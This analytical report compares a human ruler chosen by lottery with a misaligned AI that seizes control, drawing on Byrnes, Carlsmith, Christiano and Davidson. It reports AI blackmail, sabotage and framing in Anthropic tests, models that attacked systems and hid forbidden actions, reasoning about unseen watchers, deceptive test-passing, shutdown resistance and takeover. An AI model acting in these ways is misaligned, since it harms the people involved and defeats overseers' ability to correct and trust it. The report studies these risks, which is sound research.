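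Puyi became emperor of China at the age of two. In his memoirs he recalled having palace eunuchs flogged as a boy. He also wanted to give one of them a cake full of iron filings to see what would happen, until his wet nurse talked him out of it. His childhood is a warning about growing up without equals, but a lottery would pick an adult who had spent years among people who could say no to them.

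Leopold II is an unusually useful case because he ruled two countries at once with very different degrees of power. He inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and shared power there with ministers and an elected parliament. Belgium extended the vote and restricted child labour during his reign. From 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. It was his personal possession, and no parliament could overrule him there. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber and ivory, took hostages to make them meet quotas, and killed or mutilated many people. Millions probably died from violence, hunger and disease, but without a census there is no reliable count. Belgium took over the territory in 1908 after an international campaign against these abuses.

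Leopold II ruled Belgium under a constitution and the Congo without one during the same years, so his character alone can't explain why Belgians fared so much better than Congolese. Someone who behaves acceptably under a constitution may do terrible things without one. The way ordinary people treat their neighbours may therefore be a poor guide to how a randomly chosen person would rule.

But Leopold's case doesn't show that power changed him. He had wanted a profitable colony before he became king, so the Congo may only have revealed what he was already willing to do. He also spent years acquiring the colony, so he is a poor example of someone who received power without seeking it. Racism is another explanation, since he might have treated Belgians better than Africans even without a parliament to stop him. Companies in the neighbouring French Congo used similar methods under an elected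 government in Paris. Leopold also used forced labour to get rubber because it made money, and a ruler with a superintelligence would need neither the money nor the forced labour.

Other monarchs are imperfect evidence too. Their families raised them to rule, and most had to keep nobles, generals or priests on their side. They also had reason to fear ambitious relatives. A lottery winner whose power was secure would not need allies or fear rivals. That might make them kinder than the average king, or it might leave them with nothing to restrain them.

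### Are tyrants cruel because they are afraid?

Some LessWrong users argue that most of the terrible things rulers have done were means to an end. Dictators purged officials who might betray them and spied on citizens who might rebel. They worked people to death because they needed roads, grain or weapons. On this view, a secure ruler with superintelligence would have none of these motives.

Dictators have also been badly informed. A comment in *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?* describes rulers who act on random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men agree. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. A superintelligence could measure the harvests itself and wouldn't misreport them to protect its career.

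These arguments make the comparative claim more plausible because they give reasons to think the ruler would lack common motives for mass killing. They are less convincing as a full account of tyranny. In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told him that the campaign was going wrong, but Mao dismissed him and pressed on. An honest adviser does little good if the ruler treats bad news as disloyalty. The superintelligence also might not be honest if it had learned to please its owner, as the bus driver's adviser did.

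A ruler's fear doesn't always match the danger. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1937, yet his secret police recorded shooting about 680,000 people in that year and the next. He may have feared a hidden conspiracy or a coming war. A superintelligence could have told him who was plotting, which might have saved nearly all the victims. But a deeply suspicious ruler might wonder what the superintelligence was hiding, or demand punishment for disloyal thoughts that could never become a threat.

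Dependence on other people has also made rulers behave better. A king who needs taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep his subjects alive and fairly content. If he ruins the harvest, he soon loses tax revenue. A ruler who needs nobody would not notice such harm through his own losses. Most people might then suffer from neglect rather than persecution, though even a careless ruler could prevent this by giving the superintelligence one standing order to look after everyone.

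Total security would also not calm rulers who enjoy hurting people or believe that their victims deserve it. Ordinary people sometimes feel this way, but laws and the fear of retaliation usually keep them from acting on it. A ruler with no enemies left would still have these feelings but would no longer have to fear retaliation.

### Does kindness depend on being caught?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist to ask whether people are good only because they might get caught if they weren't. He describes himself as unusually scrupulous about honesty, but when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed.

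The pessimist argues that the thought of being caught deters him only because it is at least faintly plausible, which it would not be for a superintelligence. A human ruler would be in a similar position, because even people who discovered the ruler's lies could do nothing about them. The pessimist adds that people start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power, so their kindness may need occasional reinforcement from others who can object.

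The optimist doubts that absolute power always corrupts, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years but "stayed pretty sane and humble". The example is reasonable, but Lee had to win elections, attract foreign investors and get along with larger neighbours, and the optimist admits that his power was not absolute. His government also held an opponent, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for 23 years. Many Singaporeans grew rich and safe under Lee, which supports the comparative claim, but Chia's imprisonment shows why a capable ruler may still be unacceptable.

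The optimist's better argument concerns the motives for honesty. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but that annoying people by openly disagreeing hardly bothers him if he is confident he's right. So other people's displeasure can't be his main fear. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and would feel he had failed even if nobody else knew.

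A person who behaves well only from fear of exposure would become dangerous on the day the lottery gave them power, even though power hadn't changed them. Someone who takes pride in honesty would not necessarily become dangerous, but the two may look identical until that day. This is one reason a good reputation is such weak evidence of how someone would use absolute power.

The source of a person's pride in a virtue may also affect whether the virtue lasts. According to Byrnes, people often become proud of a trait because someone they admire approves of it, but pride can also grow from something a person already enjoys. He thinks his own honesty grew partly out of a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. Pride that grows from enjoyment seems more likely to survive absolute power, because a ruler whose virtues came from the approval of friends might lose them once courtiers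 replaced those friends.

Byrnes thinks such virtue can survive absolute power, but not automatically, and even a sincere conscience faces a dilemma that he describes for AIs. If an AI's sense of right and wrong keeps adjusting to feedback, the feedback may become misleading as the world changes, but if it stops adjusting, its old reactions may no longer fit. A ruler surrounded by flatterers could slowly learn that everything they do is fine. A ruler who ignored everyone and relied on the conscience they grew up with might feel nothing when ordering the superintelligence to copy a person's mind or edit their memories, because nobody had taught them to find such things troubling.

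### Longer than any reign

Nobody has observed a person who had total security, no equals and centuries to live. A ruler chosen at forty who reached the age of 500 would have spent 92% of their life in power. Their ordinary upbringing, which is the main reason to expect ordinary decency, would be a small part of their life, centuries in the past.

Changes too rare to notice in past reigns could become likely over such a long time. Suppose that in each year a kind ruler has a chance c of turning permanently cruel. The probability that the ruler is still kind after t years is

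(1 − c)^t.

If c is one in a thousand, this is 97% after thirty years, 37% after 1,000 years, and less than 1% after 5,000 years. A historian who studied thirty-year reigns would therefore hardly see the danger.

The chance of turning cruel might fall over time, if most people who go bad do so in the first few decades and those who stay kind become more settled in their habits. Cruel rulers might also recover. If a kind ruler had a 0.1% chance of turning cruel each year and a cruel one had a 0.9% chance of turning kind again, the ruler would be cruel about a tenth of the time in the long run, which would still be enough time to do something irreversible.

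A ruler who took seriously the risk that power would make them less kind could order the superintelligence, at the start, to refuse certain orders later. This safeguard would work only if the ruler could never cancel it, so they would have to give up some power when they probably felt least in need of protection from themselves.

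## How alien would a misaligned AI's goals be?

Even a ruler who turned cruel after a thousand years might have been a better choice than a misaligned AI, depending on the AI's goals. Almost any ruler who kept people alive and reasonably content would be better than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. But a misaligned AI need not have alien goals, because some unintended goals are much closer to human ones than others.

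Researchers have three main pictures of a misaligned AI. In the bleakest, training gives the AI goals unrelated to human values, so it is indifferent to people and uses Earth for its own purposes. In another, the AI mostly wants strange things but cares very slightly about people, perhaps enough to leave them a small part of the universe. In the most hopeful, the AI has values most people would recognise, such as honesty and compassion, but is misaligned because it does not obey its makers and takes control when it disagrees with them.

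### Why an AI might be indifferent

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith summarises their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, training rewards behaviour, so an AI ends up with whatever "complex tangle of strange alien drives" happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. The world that best satisfies those drives would be one that humans consider basically valueless, and a superintelligence could take over and create it.

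People who expect a misaligned AI's goals to be alien often compare its training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but it gave them a taste for sex and sugar rather than a wish to spread their genes. When technology allowed, people made condoms and ice cream. An AI might likewise want something that only coincided with good behaviour during training, and later pursue it in a form nobody had foreseen.

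In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes considers "brain-like" AI, which would learn from rewards and plan ahead roughly as he thinks the human brain does. A system that can found companies or invent new sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes sees only two explanations, in practice, for how it chooses them. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates skilled humans.

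Byrnes argues that searching for whatever works makes a system ruthless unless its programmers go out of their way to prevent this. If they reward it when the user is happy, it looks for the surest way to bring that about, which might be to drug the user by force. If they punish it for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain this tendency, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent. In his view, today's language models are less ruthless because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, and most people aren't ruthless.

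Byrnes does not expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years to see whether they have produced new sciences and industries. Humans have in effect passed this test, inventing writing, science and industry with nobody to copy and with much the same brains they had in the Pleistocene. The AIs would need some method for deciding which of their new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks that method could work for centuries only if it rested on consequentialism, and that what the AIs had learned from human text would matter less and less. He expects the same result whether developers reach superintelligence by modifying language models or by inventing something else.

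A commenter pointed out that human inventors also pursue goals, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. An AI that learned from people how to invent things might pick up those instincts too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate how that person changes in between. This may be a limit of present models rather than of imitation itself. The commenter wasn't very reassured either, and expected developers to make such AIs ruthless by accident unless they really knew what they were doing or got extremely lucky.

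But a ruthless AI need not have alien goals. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers an AI whose only social drive is to enjoy other people's pleasure. He thinks it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. This AI would be as ruthless as a paperclip maximiser, but it would be pursuing something most people value. Anyone who thinks only pleasure matters might call the result nearly perfect, and even Byrnes, who wants something much better, says it is not the worst possible future. His argument therefore explains how an AI could come to treat people terribly, but concluding that its future would be worth nothing also requires Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about alien drives.

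### Would it spare people a few stars?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, thinks it quite likely that an AI in control would care about people a little. He argued this with Soares on LessWrong in 2023. He defined this kindness narrowly, as using at least some resources to help weak creatures that already exist get what they want. Humans have a little of this kindness towards cows. People kill cows for food but wouldn't kill them for no reason, and some try to work out what cows would like.

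Christiano guessed that humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to weak creatures of some kind. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and by his guess they are at least a million times kinder than that, so he found their confidence hard to justify.

People could live extremely well on even these small fractions. If the AI controlled the 10^20 stars in the earlier model, a trillionth of them would be 100 million, or one star for every 80 people alive. A billionth would be about twelve stars per person.

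Christiano proposes that training leaves a mind with many separate preferences, and that a tiny preference for kindness would rarely interfere with anything, so there would be little pressure to remove it. AI developers also train their systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind, neither of which happened in human evolution.

One objection is that people who expect an AI to be kind are treating a human quirk as universal, as they would be if they liked art and therefore expected an AI to like it too. Christiano replied that any species about to build a superintelligence would want to know whether it would be kind, so humans' own kindness isn't the reason they ask.

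Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that he thought made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to predict what others will do. He expected no kindness from an AI because it would not share this history. Christiano drew the opposite lesson, taking the ten causes as evidence that there are many ways to become kind. He also argued that when many causes contribute, the total varies less from one kind of mind to another. With ten independent causes of equal size, the spread relative to the average is 1/√10, or about 0.32, of what a single cause would give. This argument applies only if AIs have their own causes of kindness, and Christiano could name some but not measure them.

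He did find one argument for Yudkowsky's side compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were smart enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so if kindness is a handicap in that training, it will eventually disappear.

Soares agreed that an AI could well provide people with an enjoyable future if it gave them a trillionth of its resources in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would do it that way. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. Soares didn't think humans were kind in Christiano's sense either. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them develop until they understood friendship. An AI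 might similarly prefer to turn people into something it liked better.

Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone, they notice if their help is unwelcome and try something else. He said they don't need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing the people they are helping. Soares still thought that people could agree to each of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have hated at the start. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

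Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected even an AI that began with some kindness to lose it through reflection. He compared this to how people once made sacrifices to sky gods and crop spirits, while their descendants stopped thinking in those terms without becoming cruel to those beings. A superintelligence might likewise drop the idea of "what existing weak creatures want". Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, answered that by the same reasoning, humans who reflected would let humanity die out and use its resources for something else, which he found implausible. If Habryka is right, a human ruler who reflected for long enough could also lose concern for existing people.

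Slight kindness might also not survive competition. If many AIs fought over resources, those that used any to help humans might lose. Greenblatt thought an AI could do whatever it needed to win and be kind afterwards. But he accepted that kindness could require more resources in an all-out race. If AIs boiled the oceans with waste heat, they would have to build huge shelters to keep people alive, and a millionth of their resources might not be enough. An AI with secure sole control would not face such a race, though it might have had to win one to gain that control.

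One participant replied that if an AI can have a trillionth part of kindness, it can also have a trillionth part of spite, or of pleasure in pushing others around. From a selfish point of view, they thought they might rather be killed than find out what such an AI would do with them. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate, and said he was disputing only the idea that it wouldn't care at all. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

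### Values learned from human writing

Language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as something that appears in AI assistants without developers having to work to instil it. Claude, the company's assistant, once promised some employees that it would bring their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would have trained it to say that. It came from imitating people, who have bodies and wear clothes.

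Carlsmith sees an important difference between AI training and evolution. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model has concepts of honesty and harm before developers start shaping its goals. It may understand honesty perfectly and still not care about it, but its goals can at least involve these concepts.

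Failures can also follow human patterns. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, some of the models began behaving badly in conversations unrelated to code. Carlsmith's interpretation is roughly that the model works out what sort of person would write such code and then becomes that person. That character comes from human writing, which includes many tyrants and sadists. So an AI could have recognisably human values and still be one that nobody would want in charge.

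A humane AI might still take control, because nearly any goal, including making people happy and free, is easier to achieve with more power. Carlsmith notes that on the traditional view, even an AI with perfect values would not let anyone shut it down. People also resist death and brainwashing without wanting to kill everyone else.

A humane AI might even have better instincts than a human ruler chosen at random. In his notes on social drives, Byrnes describes two good ones, pleasure in a friend's happiness and the wish for a friend's approval, and a hostile counterpart to each, pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He thinks engineers designing an AI's drives could and should leave out the hostile pair. A human chosen at random would have all four. But Byrnes is describing a carefully designed AI, and a misaligned AI is by definition one whose designers partly failed.

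### Does "not human" mean "worthless"?

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic, discussed the inference from alien motives to a worthless future. He called it a modern version of the old fragility argument, which holds that an AI's values have to be exactly right. He was willing to assume that this is true of an AI with long-term goals and unlimited power, but not of every AI with alien motives.

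Carlsmith compared AIs with strange motives to programs that classify images. If a picture of a gorilla is altered in the right way, such a program will label it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. The program clearly processes images in an alien way, but it still classifies most ordinary pictures correctly, including many unlike those in its training. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might behave well in nearly every situation it meets.

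Carlsmith hopes that developers can build AIs that refuse outright to do certain things, such as resist shutdown, in the way that an honest person refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent five later. Someone with a slightly different concept of honesty, whom he calls "shmonest", would refuse to make a slightly different set of statements and might still be safe to deal with. So small errors in an AI's motive for refusing need not be disastrous.

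Carlsmith hopes for AIs that do not rule. Comparing a human ruler with a misaligned AI means assuming that the refusals have already failed and the AI has taken control. His argument is therefore a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about how good the future would be after one.

He called giving anyone unlimited power over the universe "a dicey game", and said he didn't feel great about a human having it either. He distinguished an AI fit to be dictator from one that people would trust more than any human in that role. The second standard is lower, and he thought it might not be very hard to meet. Current AI characters already seemed to him nicer than many people in everyday dealings, although he recognised that this is different from being fit for absolute power.

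A separate objection is that paperclips suggest something sterile, with one pattern repeated forever. Christiano attributed this objection to people whose view he thought Soares had misunderstood. By his account, they find it more realistic to imagine AIs with desires that are strange to us but varied, and that arose from the same sort of selection as our own. They think humans would owe such AIs some of the respect that humans would hope for if the positions were reversed. Soares had written a parable to show that a future shaped by such AIs could still be a terrible loss. Christiano thought the parable worked mainly because its AI wanted silly, simple things and killed everyone.

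Much depends on whether anyone in the AI's world would be there to enjoy it. Most people would see some value in a huge civilisation of minds with their own friendships, jokes and ambitions, however odd it seemed, but none in the same machinery if nobody experienced anything. Soares expected few random superintelligences to be conscious, but an AI could create conscious minds without being conscious itself.

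The claim that a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI is fairly safe if the AI's goals really are alien. It is harder to say how often a real misaligned AI would have such goals.

### What current models do

Anthropic has tested its models in invented situations that tempt them to do wrong. In one, a model reads company emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Two other tests tempt it to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do these things. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the three tests.

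| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked although the AI in them faced no temptation itself. The researchers needed about 28 times as much text to get the same result from examples that resembled the tests. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

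These results somewhat favour the more hopeful picture. Training on ordinary ethical advice probably would not change how a model treats Kyle unless the model already had some general idea of decent behaviour that the training could strengthen. But training on examples that closely resembled the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

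The good behaviour also seems to depend partly on the model playing the character of Claude. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in science fiction. Even after training, models gave different answers about "Claude's" views and their own. If a superintelligence grew out of such a model, it's unclear whether the character would still determine how it behaved.

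Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. So people can't infer a model's values just from the examples of good conduct it learned from.

Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the blackmail as role-play.

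The models' misconduct reveals little about their ultimate goals. When Carlsmith surveyed such incidents in 2025, the models mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, be helpful, play a recognisable character or preserve themselves. He had not seen a model conclude that it should take over because its favourite world was worthless to humans. He complains that people who count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard rarely count all the uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy.

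### Why good conduct proves little

A model that splits an imaginary $100 fairly in a sharing game gives up nothing, and in the blackmail test it has only one man and his emails to exploit. No experiment can give an AI control of the universe, so researchers have to guess how it would behave with great power from how it behaves with little. The same is true of people, as Leopold II's rule in Belgium and the Congo shows, but there are records of how some people behaved with great power and none for AIs.

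A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Carlsmith quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model that was deciding whether to give a false answer. Much of it is gibberish, but it expresses concern about "meta-level watchers" and notes that they "cannot see internal reasoning". An AI that planned to take over would have good reason to pass its tests until it was strong enough that failing them no longer mattered. If an AI is deliberately misleading its testers, more tests of the same kind won't help. The comparison with condoms and ice cream leaves out this danger, because humans never deceived evolution.

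Written reasoning is also becoming a less useful guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Researchers can try to read a model's internal activity instead, but the methods for doing this are still developing.

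An AI would probably also change a great deal on the way to power. Carlsmith imagines a digital copy of a human brain that we have come to know very well. It would be foolish to give the copy an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day we trusted it with something important. An AI that became superintelligent and took control within a few months would have gone through a similarly untested increase in intelligence.

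An AI that has taken control is less likely than the average AI to respect people's choices, because an AI that respects them would usually leave people in charge. The good behaviour of millions of assistants is evidence about the average AI, but only weak evidence about one that takes control, just as the decency of most neighbours is weak evidence about the kind of person who stages a coup. This selection effect is smaller if AIs sometimes take over from good motives, such as stopping a war, but it is unlikely to disappear.

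### The human against each AI

An AI that is indifferent to people would kill everyone but have no wish to torture them, so its future would be worth about zero. A randomly chosen human ruler would probably be better than that. The main objection is that a few people would use the power to create a hell, and if there are too many of them, the random ruler would be the worse choice.

If the AI cares slightly about people and leaves them a trillionth of the stars, how it compares with the ruler depends on whether one counts only the people now alive or all the good that could be done with the universe. A trillionth is one star for every 80 people, already more than they could use, so people now alive might do about as well under the AI as under the ruler. They might even be freer, because an AI that fenced off the solar system and ignored them would not care what they read. But a trillionth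 is a tiny share of the universe, and a ruler who did some good with even a millionth of the stars would do far better. The AI looks much worse by both measures if its small concern for people includes spite or a wish to remake them.

A humane AI could beat the human outright. Davidson, for one, expects AIs to be nicer than the people who would seize power. Since a humane AI does not have alien goals, its success would not refute the comparative claim, but it would make the claim less useful to anyone choosing between real futures. Suppose a random ruler's future is worth h on average, a humane AI's is worth v, and every other misaligned AI's is worth zero. If a share q of the AIs that take control are humane, the human is the better bet whenever

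h > qv.

If humane AIs ruled twice as well as a random person, an AI would be the better bet only if more than half of the AIs that took over were humane. Tests of current models don't show that they would be, and the selection effect makes it less likely. On present evidence, the human is still the better bet, but by much less than the comparison with paperclips suggests. That advantage could disappear if hell-makers are common enough to bring h close to zero.

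## What if the ruler seized power, or is cruel?

So far, this report has compared an AI that took control with a human chosen by lottery. This favors the human, because taking control is a bad sign about the AI's character. But nobody plans to hold such a lottery, and if one person ever has sole control of a superintelligence, it will probably be somebody who schemed or fought for it. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson compares such a person with an AI that took control, and says he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad".

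### Why AIs might start out nicer than people

Davidson thinks that people fall far short of their own moral standards even before any of them seizes power, while today's AI systems are mostly patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to what shaped each of them. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them survive and reproduce. People still often gain from behaving badly, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers, by contrast, choose an AI's training data and can monitor what it does and even some of what it thinks. They will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by accident, but Davidson expects them to reward good behaviour far more than evolution or any upbringing has.

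He admits that this may stop working once AIs become superhuman, because developers might then reward an AI for fooling them. He hopes they can avoid this by bootstrapping, or using AIs they already trust to supervise slightly more capable ones. When he posted an early version on LessWrong, one commenter thought any such oversight was quite unlikely to catch a superhuman AI being selfish.

The same commenter pointed out that people also talk more nicely than they act, and that AI agents might behave much as we do if they faced the same temptations, which they haven't yet. In the AI's favour, the commenter noted that large restaurant chains often give better service than small proprietors because they have more reputation to lose, and that an AI company whose model talks to millions of people is in a similar position. This is a good reason to expect polite assistants, but little reason to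 expect an AI that has taken over to treat people well, since neither it nor its makers would then have any customers to lose.

### What a takeover reveals

Most decent people and most well-behaved AIs would not seize power, so the humans and AIs that do are probably worse than average.

Davidson first pictures how good a ruler's values might be as two bell curves, one for humans and one for AIs. The AI curve is centred higher because he expects AIs to be nicer on average, and it is wider because we know less about what future AIs will want than about what people are like. A line on the graph marks how bad someone's values must be before they would seize power. Much more of the AI curve lies far below that line, so the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average.

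Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the quality of human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Zero here stands for the average human, not for an empty universe. Suppose everyone below −1 seizes power. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of everything below a cut-off c is

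μ − σλ, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z) and z = (c − μ)/σ.

In this formula, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area to the left of z. About 16% of humans fall below the cut-off, and for them λ is 1.53, so the average human seizer scores about −1.5. About 25% of AIs fall below it, with a λ of 1.26, so the average AI seizer scores 1 − 3 × 1.26, or about −2.8. Although the average AI scores one point higher than the average human, the average AI seizer scores more than a point lower than the average human seizer.

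Davidson says the line on his graph isn't quite the right way to think about the question. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect other people's freedom, property and laws, and only partly on what they ultimately want, since power helps with almost any goal. In an AI, that restraint comes largely from corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, but weaker evidence that they failed to give it good values. One failure could easily happen without the other if, as some people at MIRI have argued, corrigibility is an unnatural trait for a mind that pursues goals.

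Davidson expects the connection to be closer in people. He thinks whoever seizes control of the world will probably be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends).

The model needs only one change to include this. Let the same fractions seize power as before, 16% of humans and 25% of AIs, but let them be the most disobedient ones instead of the ones with the worst values. If disobedience has a correlation of ρ with bad values, the average seizer scores

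μ − ρσλ.

Setting ρ to 1 gives the earlier result. The table also includes a correlation of 0.9 for humans and 0.3 for AIs.

| Ruler | ρ | Average quality of values |
|---|---|---|
| Human seizer | 1 | −1.5 |
| AI seizer | 1 | −2.8 |
| Human seizer | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| AI seizer | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Random ruler | no selection | 0 |

The order has reversed, although neither the typical human nor the typical AI has changed. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows any of the means, spreads or correlations. They do show which disagreement matters most. With these means and spreads, the AI seizer is better than the human one whenever

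ρ(AI) < 0.26 + 0.40 × ρ(human).

If the human correlation is 0.9, an AI correlation of up to about 0.6 still favours the AI.

A correlation of 0.3 is probably too low for the AI, because the same company would use similar methods to instil both obedience and good values. Whatever went wrong with one could well have gone wrong with the other, and Davidson accepts that this is probably true to some extent. The figure for humans might be too high, because someone with fairly ordinary values might seize a superintelligence out of fear of what a rival would do with it.

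It also seems unlikely that 16% of people would take over the world if they could. If only one person in a thousand would, and the correlation is still 0.9, the average human seizer scores about −3.0, slightly worse than the AI at its worst in the table. How strict the selection is depends on how a person could get control. One commenter noted that if AI companies guard their models badly, the ruler may be whoever was ruthless and capable enough to steal one. If they guard them well, the candidates are mostly people who already work at the companies or oversee them. These people have their own ambitions, but not all of them had to commit a crime to reach that position.

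This selection doesn't apply to someone chosen by lot. In the model, a random ruler is far better than the AI seizer at −2.8 and about level with the AI seizer at −0.1. So one can agree with Davidson that an AI would rule better than a human who seized power and still accept the comparative claim about a random ruler.

### How good could an AI's values be?

The model simply assumed that the average AI has better values than the average human. Many of Davidson's critics reject that assumption.

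Davidson doesn't expect AIs to care about anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that humans and AIs both pick up, so people should at least be able to understand an AI's goals. He expects developers largely to succeed in making those goals good, because they will try hard. He thinks people overstate the worry that an AI's values might shift as it learned more, because a human ruler's values could shift for the same reason. For example, people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, although they also loved their friends, games and food. Their stated morality didn't survive later discoveries.

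One critic replied that neural networks often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. A system that was supposed to recognise tumours in photographs learned to recognise measuring rulers instead. Another participant pointed out that a measuring ruler is a human concept, so the example shows that an AI may have the wrong goal, not that its goal will be incomprehensible. The critic conceded this but expected more complex systems to have stranger goals, while admitting that this was only an intuition. Some evidence supports it. When researchers describe in words what one part of a network does, then replace that part with something that follows their description, the network often stops working properly, so the concepts inside these systems don't match ours very neatly.

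One commenter objected that Davidson's argument holds only if alignment is easy. The commenter expected developers to rely more and more on rewarding AIs for results, which would make alignment harder. Davidson asked whether that affected how bad an AI's rule would be, or only how likely a takeover was. The commenter thought it affected both. Another critic said that a takeover would hardly change his opinion of an AI's values, because he already expected them to be almost unrelated to ours.

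If the critics are right, the AI curve should be centred lower. With a correlation of 0.3, the average AI seizer scores 1.14 points below the average AI, so it scores higher than the human seizer as long as the AI mean is above about −0.2. Davidson's conclusion would therefore still hold if AIs were only as good as people on average, but not if their values were much worse.

Davidson himself has doubts about how developers will train future AIs. Current models are nice largely because they are trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. But developers are running out of internet text, so he expects future models to learn mostly by completing tasks in automated environments, such as games, software projects and AI research, where a program checks and rewards the results. This would favour drives that make an AI productive. It might come to want steady progress every minute, tidy code and no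 wasted effort, and to dislike running short of time on an unfinished task. An AI that ruled the universe with those drives might do little that any human would value. Carlsmith observes that misbehaving models mostly seem to be trying to finish a task, which fits this worry.

Davidson guesses that developers will give plenty of kindness training to AIs that work as carers, teachers or salespeople, but only a little to AIs that manage warehouses or design chips. As one remedy, he suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company, where it has colleagues and customers and someone occasionally checks how it treats them. Even without this, he expects AIs with a mixture of drives to waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value.

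He also thinks humans are more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from another powerful civilisation, and calls this "a very big deal". But a human ruler could ask a superintelligence what to do, so an AI would have this advantage only if the human wouldn't listen, as Mao did not listen to his defence minister.

At least one reader finished the post more convinced that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover, though still very uncertain. Another preferred the human because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause that. Someone replied that no human has ever been able to do without other people. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed their cooperation, and with a superintelligence he might have replaced nearly everyone with people or machines he liked better.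 This is a fair warning about Hitler, but it is less persuasive about people in general, since most have never wanted to replace their neighbours.

### Why cruelty is different from indifference

The bell curves have no lowest score, but an AI that doesn't care about people can't do worse than leave the universe without any. Suppose an empty universe scores −2. About five in eight of the AIs that seized power because of their bad values score below that. If all of these are merely indifferent and we count them as −2, the average AI seizer scores −1.8 instead of −2.8, only slightly worse than the human seizer's −1.5. A cruel human's rule could still score below −2, because a person in constant agony is worse off than someone who doesn't exist.

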